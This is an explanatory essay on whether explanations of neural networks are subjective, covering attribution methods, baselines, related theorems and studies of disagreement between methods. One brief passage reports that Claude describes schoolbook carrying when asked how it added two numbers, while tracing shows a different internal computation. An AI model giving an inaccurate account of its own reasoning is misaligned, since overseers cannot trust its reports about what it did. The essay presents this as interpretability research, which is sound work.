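# Whether Human-Understandable Explanations of Neural Networks Are Subjective

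## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, tries to explain in human terms what neural networks do. Banks use these networks to judge loan applications and hospitals use them to read scans, and the people affected often want to know why a network gave the answer it did. Researchers have developed very different methods for explaining this. Some score the inputs behind one answer, some summarise the whole network, some replace it with a simpler model, and some trace the computation inside it. Researchers have no agreed standard for when any of these explanations is good enough, and several have concluded that there can't be one because whether an explanation suffices is subjective.

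### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into an output through many small steps. Suppose a bank feeds its network four facts about each applicant: income, debts, late payments in the past two years, and years in the present job. Each small step, or unit, multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive:

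h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

Here the x's are the four facts, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable constant. The next layer of units does the same with the h's, and the last unit gives the probability that the applicant will default. The weights start out random. A training program then goes through thousands of past loans, adjusting every weight in the direction that slightly reduces the prediction error.

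The bank ends up with a file of numbers. A small network with two layers of a hundred units has 10,701. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of 62 million for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. The bank can inspect every number, compute the output for any applicant, and change any weight to see what happens. But it can't tell just by reading the numbers why late payments count for more with one applicant than with another, or whether the network has learned to use a stand-in for something the law forbids it to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

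Unlike physicists, who observe a system to find its equations, researchers who study a neural network have the complete equations from the start but lack an understanding of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this gap using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its physical machinery carries out the algorithm. The weights specify nearly everything at the third level, but people who ask for an explanation usually want one at either of the first two.

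### One refused loan, explained several ways

Suppose an applicant has an income of 30,000, debts of 18,000 and three late payments. The network estimates a 31 per cent risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent.

The bank might start with a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after a network has been trained and doesn't change the network. If it covers only this one prediction, it is also a local explanation. A common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution. Suppose a typical applicant has a predicted risk of 12 per cent and this applicant's is 19 points higher. Feature attribution might assign 11 of those points to late payments, 6 to debts and 2 to income. Another kind of local explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, with one late payment instead of three, the applicant's predicted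 risk would have been 18 per cent and the bank would have approved the application.

A global explanation covers the network's behaviour for all applicants. The bank could fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, and use it as the explanation. The surrogate might be a short rule that refuses anyone who has more than two late payments or whose debts exceed their yearly income. If the rule agrees with the network on nine applicants in ten, it is a fair summary with a known error rate. Zhang and colleagues treat local and global as the ends of a scale, since an explanation can also cover a group of similar inputs.

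The bank could instead replace the network with an inherently interpretable model, one whose own form serves as its explanation. For example, it might use a scorecard that gives two points for each late payment and three for debts above half of income, and refuse anyone who scores seven or more. Our applicant scores nine. The scorecard is a global explanation and the applicant's sum is a local one. Both are exact, because the scorecard determines the decision. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer such models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build one that can do what a large language model does.

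A mechanistic explanation describes the computation inside a network that produces its behaviour. Barez and colleagues require such an explanation to examine the network's internal parts and to use interventions to establish cause and effect. For example, a researcher might find a unit whose value rises when late payments and debts are both high, reset it to its value for a typical applicant, and see the predicted risk fall from 31 to 15 per cent. This is evidence that the unit helped produce the refusal, whereas the attribution scores gave no information about the network's internal steps.

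### Faithful and understandable

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does or computes. An explanation can easily be faithful without being understandable. The complete list of 10,701 weights is perfectly faithful to the bank's network, but it would be useless to the applicant. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language networks, counts "simply print all weights" as a global explanation, though at arguably the lowest possible level of abstraction.

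The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on a similar question. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and to challenge the result. The court suggested that it could help to say how much different data would have changed the outcome, much like the sentence about one late payment instead of three.

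An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being easy to follow but false of the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When a user asks Claude, the company's language model, how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude's written answer describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers traced the internal computation and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. Their tracing captures only a fraction of the computation and can introduce artefacts, so this account is also incomplete.

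An explanation can give the right output, as carrying the one gives 95, without matching the model's steps, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. The schoolbook account has behavioural faithfulness wherever Claude adds correctly, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness.

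In practice, faithfulness and understandability conflict. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a complete account of a network is more than a person can take in, so an understandable account has to leave things out. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a study of vision models, adds that simplified rules are easier to grasp but can mislead people if they aren't faithful.

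### Where the doubts began

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature suggested the latter.

He found that some authors meant transparency, a grasp of how the model works, which came in three versions. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Other authors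 meant post-hoc explanation, which may be informative without revealing how the model works.

The common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not is really several claims, one for each of these senses of "interpretable". A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. Lipton thought that a compact network could be more transparent than a deep enough decision tree, and he asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first.

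He also made an early concession to subjectivity. How much time is "reasonable" for working through a model is subjective, he wrote, although human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is a generous margin, but it excludes a lot. At one multiplication a second, using each of AlexNet's weights just once would take about two years without sleep. (Simulatability has since acquired a looser sense that experimenters can measure: how well a person given an explanation can predict the model's output.)

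A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", which made the person part of the concept. They noticed that researchers were mostly relying on a sense that you'll know it when you see it. They didn't think this foolish, since human beings are the right test subjects, but it doesn't settle how to compare models. One model may use very few inputs, and another may judge each case by its similarity to very few stored examples. Both are sparse, and it is unclear which is more interpretable. To settle such questions, they proposed evaluating interpretability at several levels.

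Zhang and colleagues tightened the definition. They proposed that explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or supply the pieces of such rules, and that understandable terms should come from knowledge of the task. By this definition, the Linux source code is interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. But Lipton's strictest kind of transparency excludes it, because nobody could run through the code in their head.

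The field has not settled the matter since. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77 per cent proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent gave a formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve. They used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched a human check on 88 per cent of 25 sampled answers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by errors of this kind.

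### The argument

Put together from the literature, the case for subjectivity has four steps:

1. An explanation of a network suffices only if somebody understands it.
2. Each approach to explanation sets its own form and its own stopping point.
3. No neutral standard ranks these forms and stopping points against one another.
4. So whether an explanation suffices is subjective.

The opening premise is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. The refused loan illustrates the point about stopping. Attribution stops at one score per input and doesn't explain why late payments earned 11 points. A surrogate has as many branches as its maker thinks a reader will tolerate. A mechanistic account can always go into more detail, from the unit to the weights that feed it, until it arrives back at the file of numbers that nobody understood in the first place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher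 Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that somebody also has to choose the metric that defines precision.

Mattioli and colleagues give the most thorough support for the claim that no neutral standard exists. They compare methods that look like technical variations on one idea, since all use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. The plain gradient method treats the explanation as something already in the model that anyone can calculate. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of scores that add up to roughly the model's output, and its inventors defended it largely by showing that the resulting pictures look right to people. A method built on one of these assumptions need not pass a test built on the other. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparing methods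 with such different assumptions may be difficult or meaningless. Barez and colleagues more cautiously list the fair comparison of methods with different goals as an open problem.

Papers state this conclusion fairly often, usually in passing. *ExplainBench* (2025), a benchmark for local explanations, contrasts interpretability with accuracy and calls interpretability "intrinsically subjective and application-dependent". *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls the evaluation of interpretability inherently subjective because it centres on human understanding. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) warns that even experts have trouble validating explanations, since "explanations are subjective, and most can be justified". If these papers are right in the strongest sense, an applicant who finds the bank's explanation inadequate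 and a bank that finds it adequate disagree only as a matter of taste.

### Five things "subjective" might mean

The wine comparison fits only the plain sense of "subjective", in which a matter is one of personal opinion. Two people with the same background and purpose can disagree about such a matter without either being wrong. For example, one loan officer might prefer the scorecard while another with the same training and job prefers the attribution scores.

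Sufficiency might instead be audience-relative, meaning that it depends on who receives the explanation. A statistician can use a table of coefficients that means nothing to the applicant. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for unifying explanation methods, calls interpretation "inherently subjective" because recipients' beliefs, expectations and background knowledge shape explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with.

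"Subjective" might mean purpose-relative. A later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a refused loan applicant who wants to strengthen the next application, or to contest a flawed premise and overturn the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the pattern across thousands of applicants, so the sentence about one late payment instead of three is little help. The same person can need both kinds of explanation at different times. *ExplainBench* conflates this sense with the plain one when it pairs "subjective" with "application-dependent".

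Or it might be method-relative. Similar attribution scores from different methods can mean different things, according to *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models. The 11 points for late payments came from comparing the applicant with a typical one, and the points may well change if the comparison is with somebody who has no debts and a spotless record. Both sets of scores can be correct because they describe different comparisons, but somebody chose which comparison to make. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that many methods have settings of this kind without stating what they mean.

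Finally, the evidence may be insufficient to decide between candidate explanations. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. Suppose two researchers trace the refusal through two different sets of units, and each account passes every test either of them can devise. Their evidence gives them no way to choose, and anyone else with the same evidence would be in the same position. Barez and colleagues discuss this problem together with the choice of labels and of level of abstraction, and link all three to "possibly subjective" human choices. But the two researchers could agree on every label and on the level of detail and still have two candidate mechanisms.

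## Explanations of single predictions and the choices inside them

The refused applicant's scores of 11, 6 and 2 points could change if we used another method or another baseline, which is the reference input the applicant is compared with. Whether this makes the scores a matter of opinion depends on what each method computes, which is easiest to see with a function we can work out by hand. Consider a "network" that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. At (2, 1) the output is 2. How much of it comes from x₁ and how much from x₂?

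### Dividing a product between its factors

The gradient consists of one slope per input, measured with the other input held fixed. For the product x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is x₂ and the slope in x₂ is x₁, so the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2). Increasing x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output by 0.01, while increasing x₂ from 1 to 1.01 raises it by 0.02.

Occlusion removes one input at a time and records how far the output falls. A network can't run with an input missing, so the user has to replace it with some value, usually zero. When the output is the product x₁x₂ and equals 2, setting either input to zero lowers it to 0, so the scores are (2, 2). Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that input, but together they add up to twice the output, so they can't be read as shares of it.

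LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes different combinations of inputs, runs the network on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The coefficients of that sum are the scores. Two inputs give four combinations, and the output is 2 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum fits all four exactly, so the scores depend on how much weight each combination gets. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives the weight of a combination with k inputs removed as exp(−k²/σ²), where the user chooses the width σ. With a very large σ, the four combinations count equally and the scores are (1, 1). With σ = 1 they are about (1.88, 1.88), and as σ shrinks towards zero they approach (2, 2), the same as occlusion.

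Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) gives the score of input i, out of P inputs, as

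φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

With the baseline (0, 0), switching x₁ first changes nothing, because 2 × 0 is still 0, and switching x₂ then adds 2. In the opposite order x₁ adds the 2. The average is (1, 1). With the baseline (1, 1) the output starts at 1. Switching x₁ to 2 adds 1 in either order, and switching x₂ adds nothing because x₂ is 1 already, so the scores are (1, 0). Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so the widely used KernelSHAP procedure estimates the scores from a sample of combinations, fitting a weighted sum much as LIME does. (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to models.)

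Integrated gradients also start from a baseline but move all the inputs together. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how the method accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Each input's score is its distance from the baseline times its average gradient along the line. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), the distances are 2 and 1, the average gradients are 0.5 and 1, and the scores are (1, 1). With a baseline of (1, 1), the scores are (1, 0). The scores match Shapley values for any product of two inputs, but not for slightly more complicated functions. For x₁²x₂ at the same point with a zero baseline, Shapley values divide the output of 4 into (2, 2), while integrated gradients divide it into (2⅔, 1⅓).

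| Method and setting | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | How fast does the output change when one input changes slightly? |
| Occlusion to zero | (2, 2) | How much output disappears when one input falls to zero? |
| LIME, very large width | (1, 1) | Which weighted sum best imitates the output over all ways of removing inputs? |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | What is each input's average part in the rise from 0 to 2? |
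| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | (1, 0) | What is each input's average part in the rise from 1 to 2? |

All the rows use the same network, and anyone can check the arithmetic, so a person who accepts one row has no reason to reject another. People can disagree only about which question to ask.

### The baseline belongs to the question

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline both satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The bank's scores add up to 19 for this reason. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applied integrated gradients with different baselines to forecasts, concludes from completeness that changing the baseline changes the question being answered. It also warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one whose value differs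 most from the baseline. Conversely, x₂ scored zero in the product example only because it equaled its baseline value.

Some baselines are still better than others for a given job. The default is usually zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this can produce odd scores because what zero means is often arbitrary. For a loan applicant, zero is an ordinary number of late payments but a very unusual income. Using the average instead avoids this problem, but then anyone of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both, even if the model relies heavily on them.

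*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a neutral input as the baseline, meaning one on the boundary between two decisions. For the bank this would be an applicant with a risk of exactly 20 per cent, and the scores would then add up to 11 points instead of 19. This baseline suits an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused the application rather than narrowly approving it. But many different applicants have a risk of exactly 20 per cent, so neutrality alone doesn't determine which to use. The paper also reviews experiments in which a baseline of zero was unreliable, and in which the best choice depended on the task and the domain.

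Another option is to compare the applicant with many people at once. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that using a background dataset is equivalent to computing the scores against each member separately and then averaging those scores. Averaging the people first and using the result as a single baseline generally gives different scores. With a background of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the product's scores average to (1, 0.5), whereas the single baseline (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.125, 0.625). The two procedures always agree only for linear models.

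Anyone using a background dataset must also choose how to replace a removed input. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common ways: use a reference value, draw a replacement from the whole population (the marginal approach), or draw it from people who match the applicant on the remaining inputs (the conditional approach). The marginal approach can create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that a network may behave strangely on such inputs, and that a dishonest developer can exploit this to build a model that discriminates against real people while its Shapley values look fair.

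The conditional approach avoids impossible people but can give credit to an input that the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives a linear example in which an input with a coefficient of zero scores as high as the input it is correlated with. If the bank's network ignores postcode but postcode is correlated with income, postcode still gets a conditional score, because knowing it helps to predict the network's output. An auditor looking for hidden stand-ins may want that, but a developer who wants to know which inputs the network uses should choose marginal scores.

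Scores can also mislead people who take them as statements about the world. Suppose one input records a true signal plus some noise, and a second input records only that noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first, even though the second has no statistical connection with the outcome. Statisticians call the second input a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero importance, which the paper considers a flaw. That criticism seems right if a doctor reads a high score as a sign of disease, but a score of zero would be wrong for someone asking which inputs the model uses.

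### How local a local explanation is

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, but their scores can fail to reflect how the network behaves near that input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested this with a function that outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ crosses zero, so one would expect x₁ to matter much more just beside the jump than far from it. LIME and SHAP gave x₁ the same score at every distance on a given side.

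This is because both methods draw replacement values from the whole population. LIME gives more weight to combinations with few inputs removed, but the weight doesn't depend on how far a replacement value is from the original. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives nearby replacements more weight. In one of their examples, the output at the chosen point is higher than the population average but lower than at any nearby point, so ordinary SHAP gives a positive score and Neighbourhood SHAP gives a negative one.

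This adds one more setting, the width of the neighbourhood. A very wide neighbourhood reproduces ordinary SHAP, and all the scores approach zero as the width does. The researchers suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths, which takes little extra computation because the same network runs can be reused for every width. Fitting a straight line to the network close to the input can also mislead. In the jump example, such a fit gave x₂ a positive score for some points just below zero, where a larger x₂ lowers the output.

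### One definition behind eight methods

If every local explanation has a neighbourhood, stated or not, one could write it into the definition. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, did so. They define local function approximation as the search for a simple model g that stays as close as possible to the network f over altered versions of one input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

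G is a class of models that people can read, such as weighted sums. Z is the neighbourhood, here a probability distribution over alterations ξ. The loss ℓ measures the gap between f and g, and it counts as valid only if an average loss of zero means that the two agree on the whole neighbourhood. (For losses that compare slopes, they may differ by a constant.)

Han and colleagues proved that eight popular methods fit this definition. Each uses a weighted sum as the readable model, and they differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

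| Method | How it alters the input | What the weighted sum has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the input by a random fraction between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the input by a fraction that approaches 1 | Gradients |
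| LIME | Zeroes random sets of inputs, weighted by an exponential formula | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Zeroes random sets of inputs, weighted by Shapley's formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Zeroes one input at a time | Drops in output |

The proof for SmoothGrad starts from the fact that a weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere, namely its list of coefficients. The coefficients that best match the network's gradients over a noisy neighbourhood are therefore the average of those gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. For integrated gradients, the alteration scales the whole input, so by the chain rule each average slope is multiplied by its input value. In the product example this gives (0.5 × 2, 1 × 1), or (1, 1) again. On 100 test cases, the researchers' own versions of the methods produced explanations very similar to those from the standard software.

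Layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function but have different internal wiring. Han and colleagues exclude it from their framework for that reason, along with DeepLIFT and several methods that make heatmaps for images. The framework therefore can't settle the dispute between layer-wise relevance propagation and gradients that Mattioli and colleagues described.

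### No explanation is best everywhere

Han and colleagues derived a "no free lunch" theorem from this definition. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any readable model could achieve when imitating the network on all inputs. Any explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood.

The proof uses the input where the explanation g* errs most. The new neighbourhood consists of random points on the line from x₀ to that input. Because the neighbourhood contains that input, g*'s largest error in it equals g*'s largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than the smallest worst-case error of any readable model.

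For the product x₁x₂, the gradient at (2, 1) gives the linear approximation x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is accurate near that point but not far from it. At (2.1, 1.1) the approximation gives 2.3, and the true value is 2.31. At (0, 0) it gives −2 instead of 0, and at (10, 10) it gives 28 instead of 100.

The theorem assumes very little about the network or the data, so it is rather weak. It rules nothing out if the network is itself a readable model, because d(f, G) is then zero. The second neighbourhood can also be as large as necessary, and may include inputs that no applicant will ever have. So the theorem shows that no explanation can work for every range of inputs, but not that an explanation fails for people who resemble the applicant.

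Han and colleagues call it futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. Once someone names one, the best explanation is the one given by the corresponding instance of the definition. On this view, different methods give conflicting scores because they approximate the network over different neighbourhoods with different losses, and practitioners who choose among them by personal preference have not specified the question they want answered.

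This answers the relativist only in part, since the neighbourhood is only one of several choices to fix. Han and colleagues say that a user must also specify the class G of readable models, the loss and the way of combining the input with the alteration. Even then, if every alteration in the neighbourhood moves debts and income together, many pairs of coefficients will match the outputs equally well. The choice of G also contains all the human preferences about what is readable, and Han and colleagues leave it to future user studies. But two people can write down and compare each of these choices.

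### A rule for choosing a method

To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues add a rule they call model recovery. If the network is itself a readable model, the method should be able to return that model. This tests the method on a case where the right answer is already known.

Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (2, 1). The gradient is (3, 1), which recovers the coefficients. Occlusion to zero, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give (6, 1), which is each coefficient multiplied by its input. By the rule, these four methods fail on continuous inputs. In a test on a linear model of life expectancy trained on World Health Organization data, the methods split as predicted.

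Their advice depends on the type of data. For continuous inputs, they recommend gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. For inputs that are only ever 0 or 1, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods qualifies for whole numbers and other discrete values, such as the bank's count of late payments, because zeroing an input can miss what happens in between. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 3 and x = 0, so a method that only switches between 3 and 0 does not detect the wave.

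The rule is useful but less neutral than it looks. The scores (6, 1) correctly measure how much each input adds to the total of 7 compared with an input of zero. They fail only because Han and colleagues want the coefficients, which describe what happens when an input changes. Someone who wants to divide the total among the inputs has no reason to accept the rule.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much such preferences can affect the result. The researchers altered the inputs that each method had ranked as unimportant and measured how much the predictions changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when the inputs were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added. An evaluation metric of this kind therefore uses a particular neighbourhood, and methods that use the same one score better.

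### What complete scores can't reveal

An applicant who reads "debts: 6 points" will probably infer that paying off some debt would lower the risk. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that such inferences about a model's behavior can be no better than random guessing. The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means, roughly, that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, and neural networks easily qualify.

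A single input is enough to show the main argument. Let its baseline be 0 and its actual value 1, and consider two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. One rises steadily. The other rises to 2 at the halfway point and is still falling when it reaches 1 at the actual value. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, even though raising the input slightly above its actual value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Any rule that uses the score to judge whether a model is rising must therefore give the same answer for both, so it can correctly identify rising models no more often than it mistakes falling ones for rising. Linearity extends this result to many inputs, because such single-input models can be added together.

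The argument holds only if a model's slope can change between the baseline and the input, and if the baseline lies outside the small region in question. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient is 1 for the steady model and −2 for the other, which is the right answer if the question concerns very small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to inferring a model's local behaviour, finding inputs it relies on spuriously, and advising people how to change a decision. Their simple remedy is to state the task and then run the model repeatedly, which can beat many of the more complicated attribution methods. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off 3,000 of debt would help, the bank can rerun the model with debts of 15,000 instead of 18,000 and compare the outputs.

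The problem also arises for simple functions, although the proof relies on functions with many bends. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves in a separate theorem that scores for single inputs can't represent even extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. Scores for groups can represent these functions, and the paper builds its own method on that. For the product, this would mean giving the whole output of 2 to x₁ and x₂ as a pair, which avoids the question of how to split it.

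### When an explanation adds information

The gradient escapes Bilodeau's theorem only in a limited sense, because it gives the slope at exactly one point, and a network's slope may be quite different a tiny distance away. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked when a local explanation provides information about other inputs that the prediction alone does not.

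Their definition starts from the set of all functions that the recipient, here the applicant, considers possible. Hearing that the risk is 31 per cent lets the applicant discard every function that gives a different number for this case. Hearing the explanation also lets the applicant discard every function that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero probability that, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation. An explanation that leaves every pattern possible is uninformative, even if it is perfectly accurate.

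This requirement is modest, since an explanation only has to exclude something. The researchers consider it necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient. It is still stricter than faithfulness, because an explanation such as "The risk is 31 per cent because the network outputs 31 per cent" is completely faithful but excludes nothing.

Gradients pass if the recipient knows that the model is linear, because the prediction and the gradient then determine the whole function. They fail if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, and they still fail if the recipient also knows an upper limit on its slopes. For any finite list of other applicants, one can alter a function in a tiny region around this applicant to give it the required gradient there without changing any prediction on the list. To rule this out, the recipient has to know a limit on how fast the gradient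 can change.

SHAP can be uninformative even though it draws on the model's behaviour far from the input. The version that Günther and colleagues studied, which uses marginal replacements, depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put such inputs in tiny regions of their own, so this version is uninformative for these trees. It becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth.

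The researchers also examined anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "anyone with more than two late payments and debts above 15,000", given together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. If the share is 100 per cent, the anchor is always informative, because it settles the decision for every case the rule covers. If the share is 99 per cent and the tree can be arbitrarily deep, the anchor is uninformative, because the exceptions could be any of the cases the rule covers, including the ones the recipient cares about.

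Another type of explanation is the counterfactual, such as the bank's statement that the risk would have been 18 per cent with one late payment. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest input with a different decision is always informative, because every closer input must share the original decision. Practical software only searches for some nearby input, without guaranteeing that it is the closest, and these weaker counterfactuals are uninformative for all differentiable functions. The bank could make its counterfactual informative by also certifying that 1,000 of extra debt never raises the risk by more than one percentage point. Since the cut-off is 20 per cent, anyone with one late payment, the same income and job history, and up to 2,000 more debt would then be guaranteed approval.

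Günther and colleagues prove that when one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, because a flexible enough function can satisfy each one in its own tiny region. This counts against the common practice of averaging many SHAP scores to understand a whole model, at least for anyone who wants a guarantee.

The theorems concern guarantees. They assume tabular data, exactly computed explanations, and a recipient who discards a function only when the evidence strictly rules it out. Trained networks are rarely as contrived as the functions in the proofs, so an explanation may well change how likely each function is without ruling any out. The researchers leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. Their concern is high-stakes decisions, where people draw firm conclusions about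 inputs the explanation doesn't cover.

Whether an explanation passes also depends on F, the recipient's prior knowledge. The same gradient is informative to an auditor who knows that the bank's model is linear, but not to an applicant who knows only that it is differentiable, or to an engineer who already knows the coefficients.

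## How often explanations of the same prediction disagree

A bank that runs several attribution methods on one refused loan will often get different rankings of the same inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and measured how common it is. They asked data scientists what they considered a disagreement, turned the answers into six measures, and applied these to six popular methods.

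### What counts as a disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

Most of the 25 people compared explanations by looking at which inputs ranked highest (21 people), whether each input pushed the prediction up or down (19), the order of the top inputs (18), and the relative order of particular inputs they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). Almost nobody compared the scores themselves, and 24 said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, since LIME gives the coefficients of a weighted sum while Shapley values are shares of a total.

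The six measures are based on these answers. Suppose one method gives our applicant scores of 11 for late payments, 6 for debts, 2 for income and 0 for years in the job, and another gives 7, 9, −2 and 1. Both rankings order the inputs by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The first four rows of the table compare the top three inputs, and the last two compare all four.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
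|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top inputs that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.8 |
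| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

Two explanations can agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another. Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs. If there are only seven, any two lists of the top five share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 even if one of the methods is useless.

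### Results for tables, text and images

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict COMPAS's ratings of high or low risk from seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants. They explained the network's predictions with six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients. In the final version of the study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, compared with 10 in the preprint.

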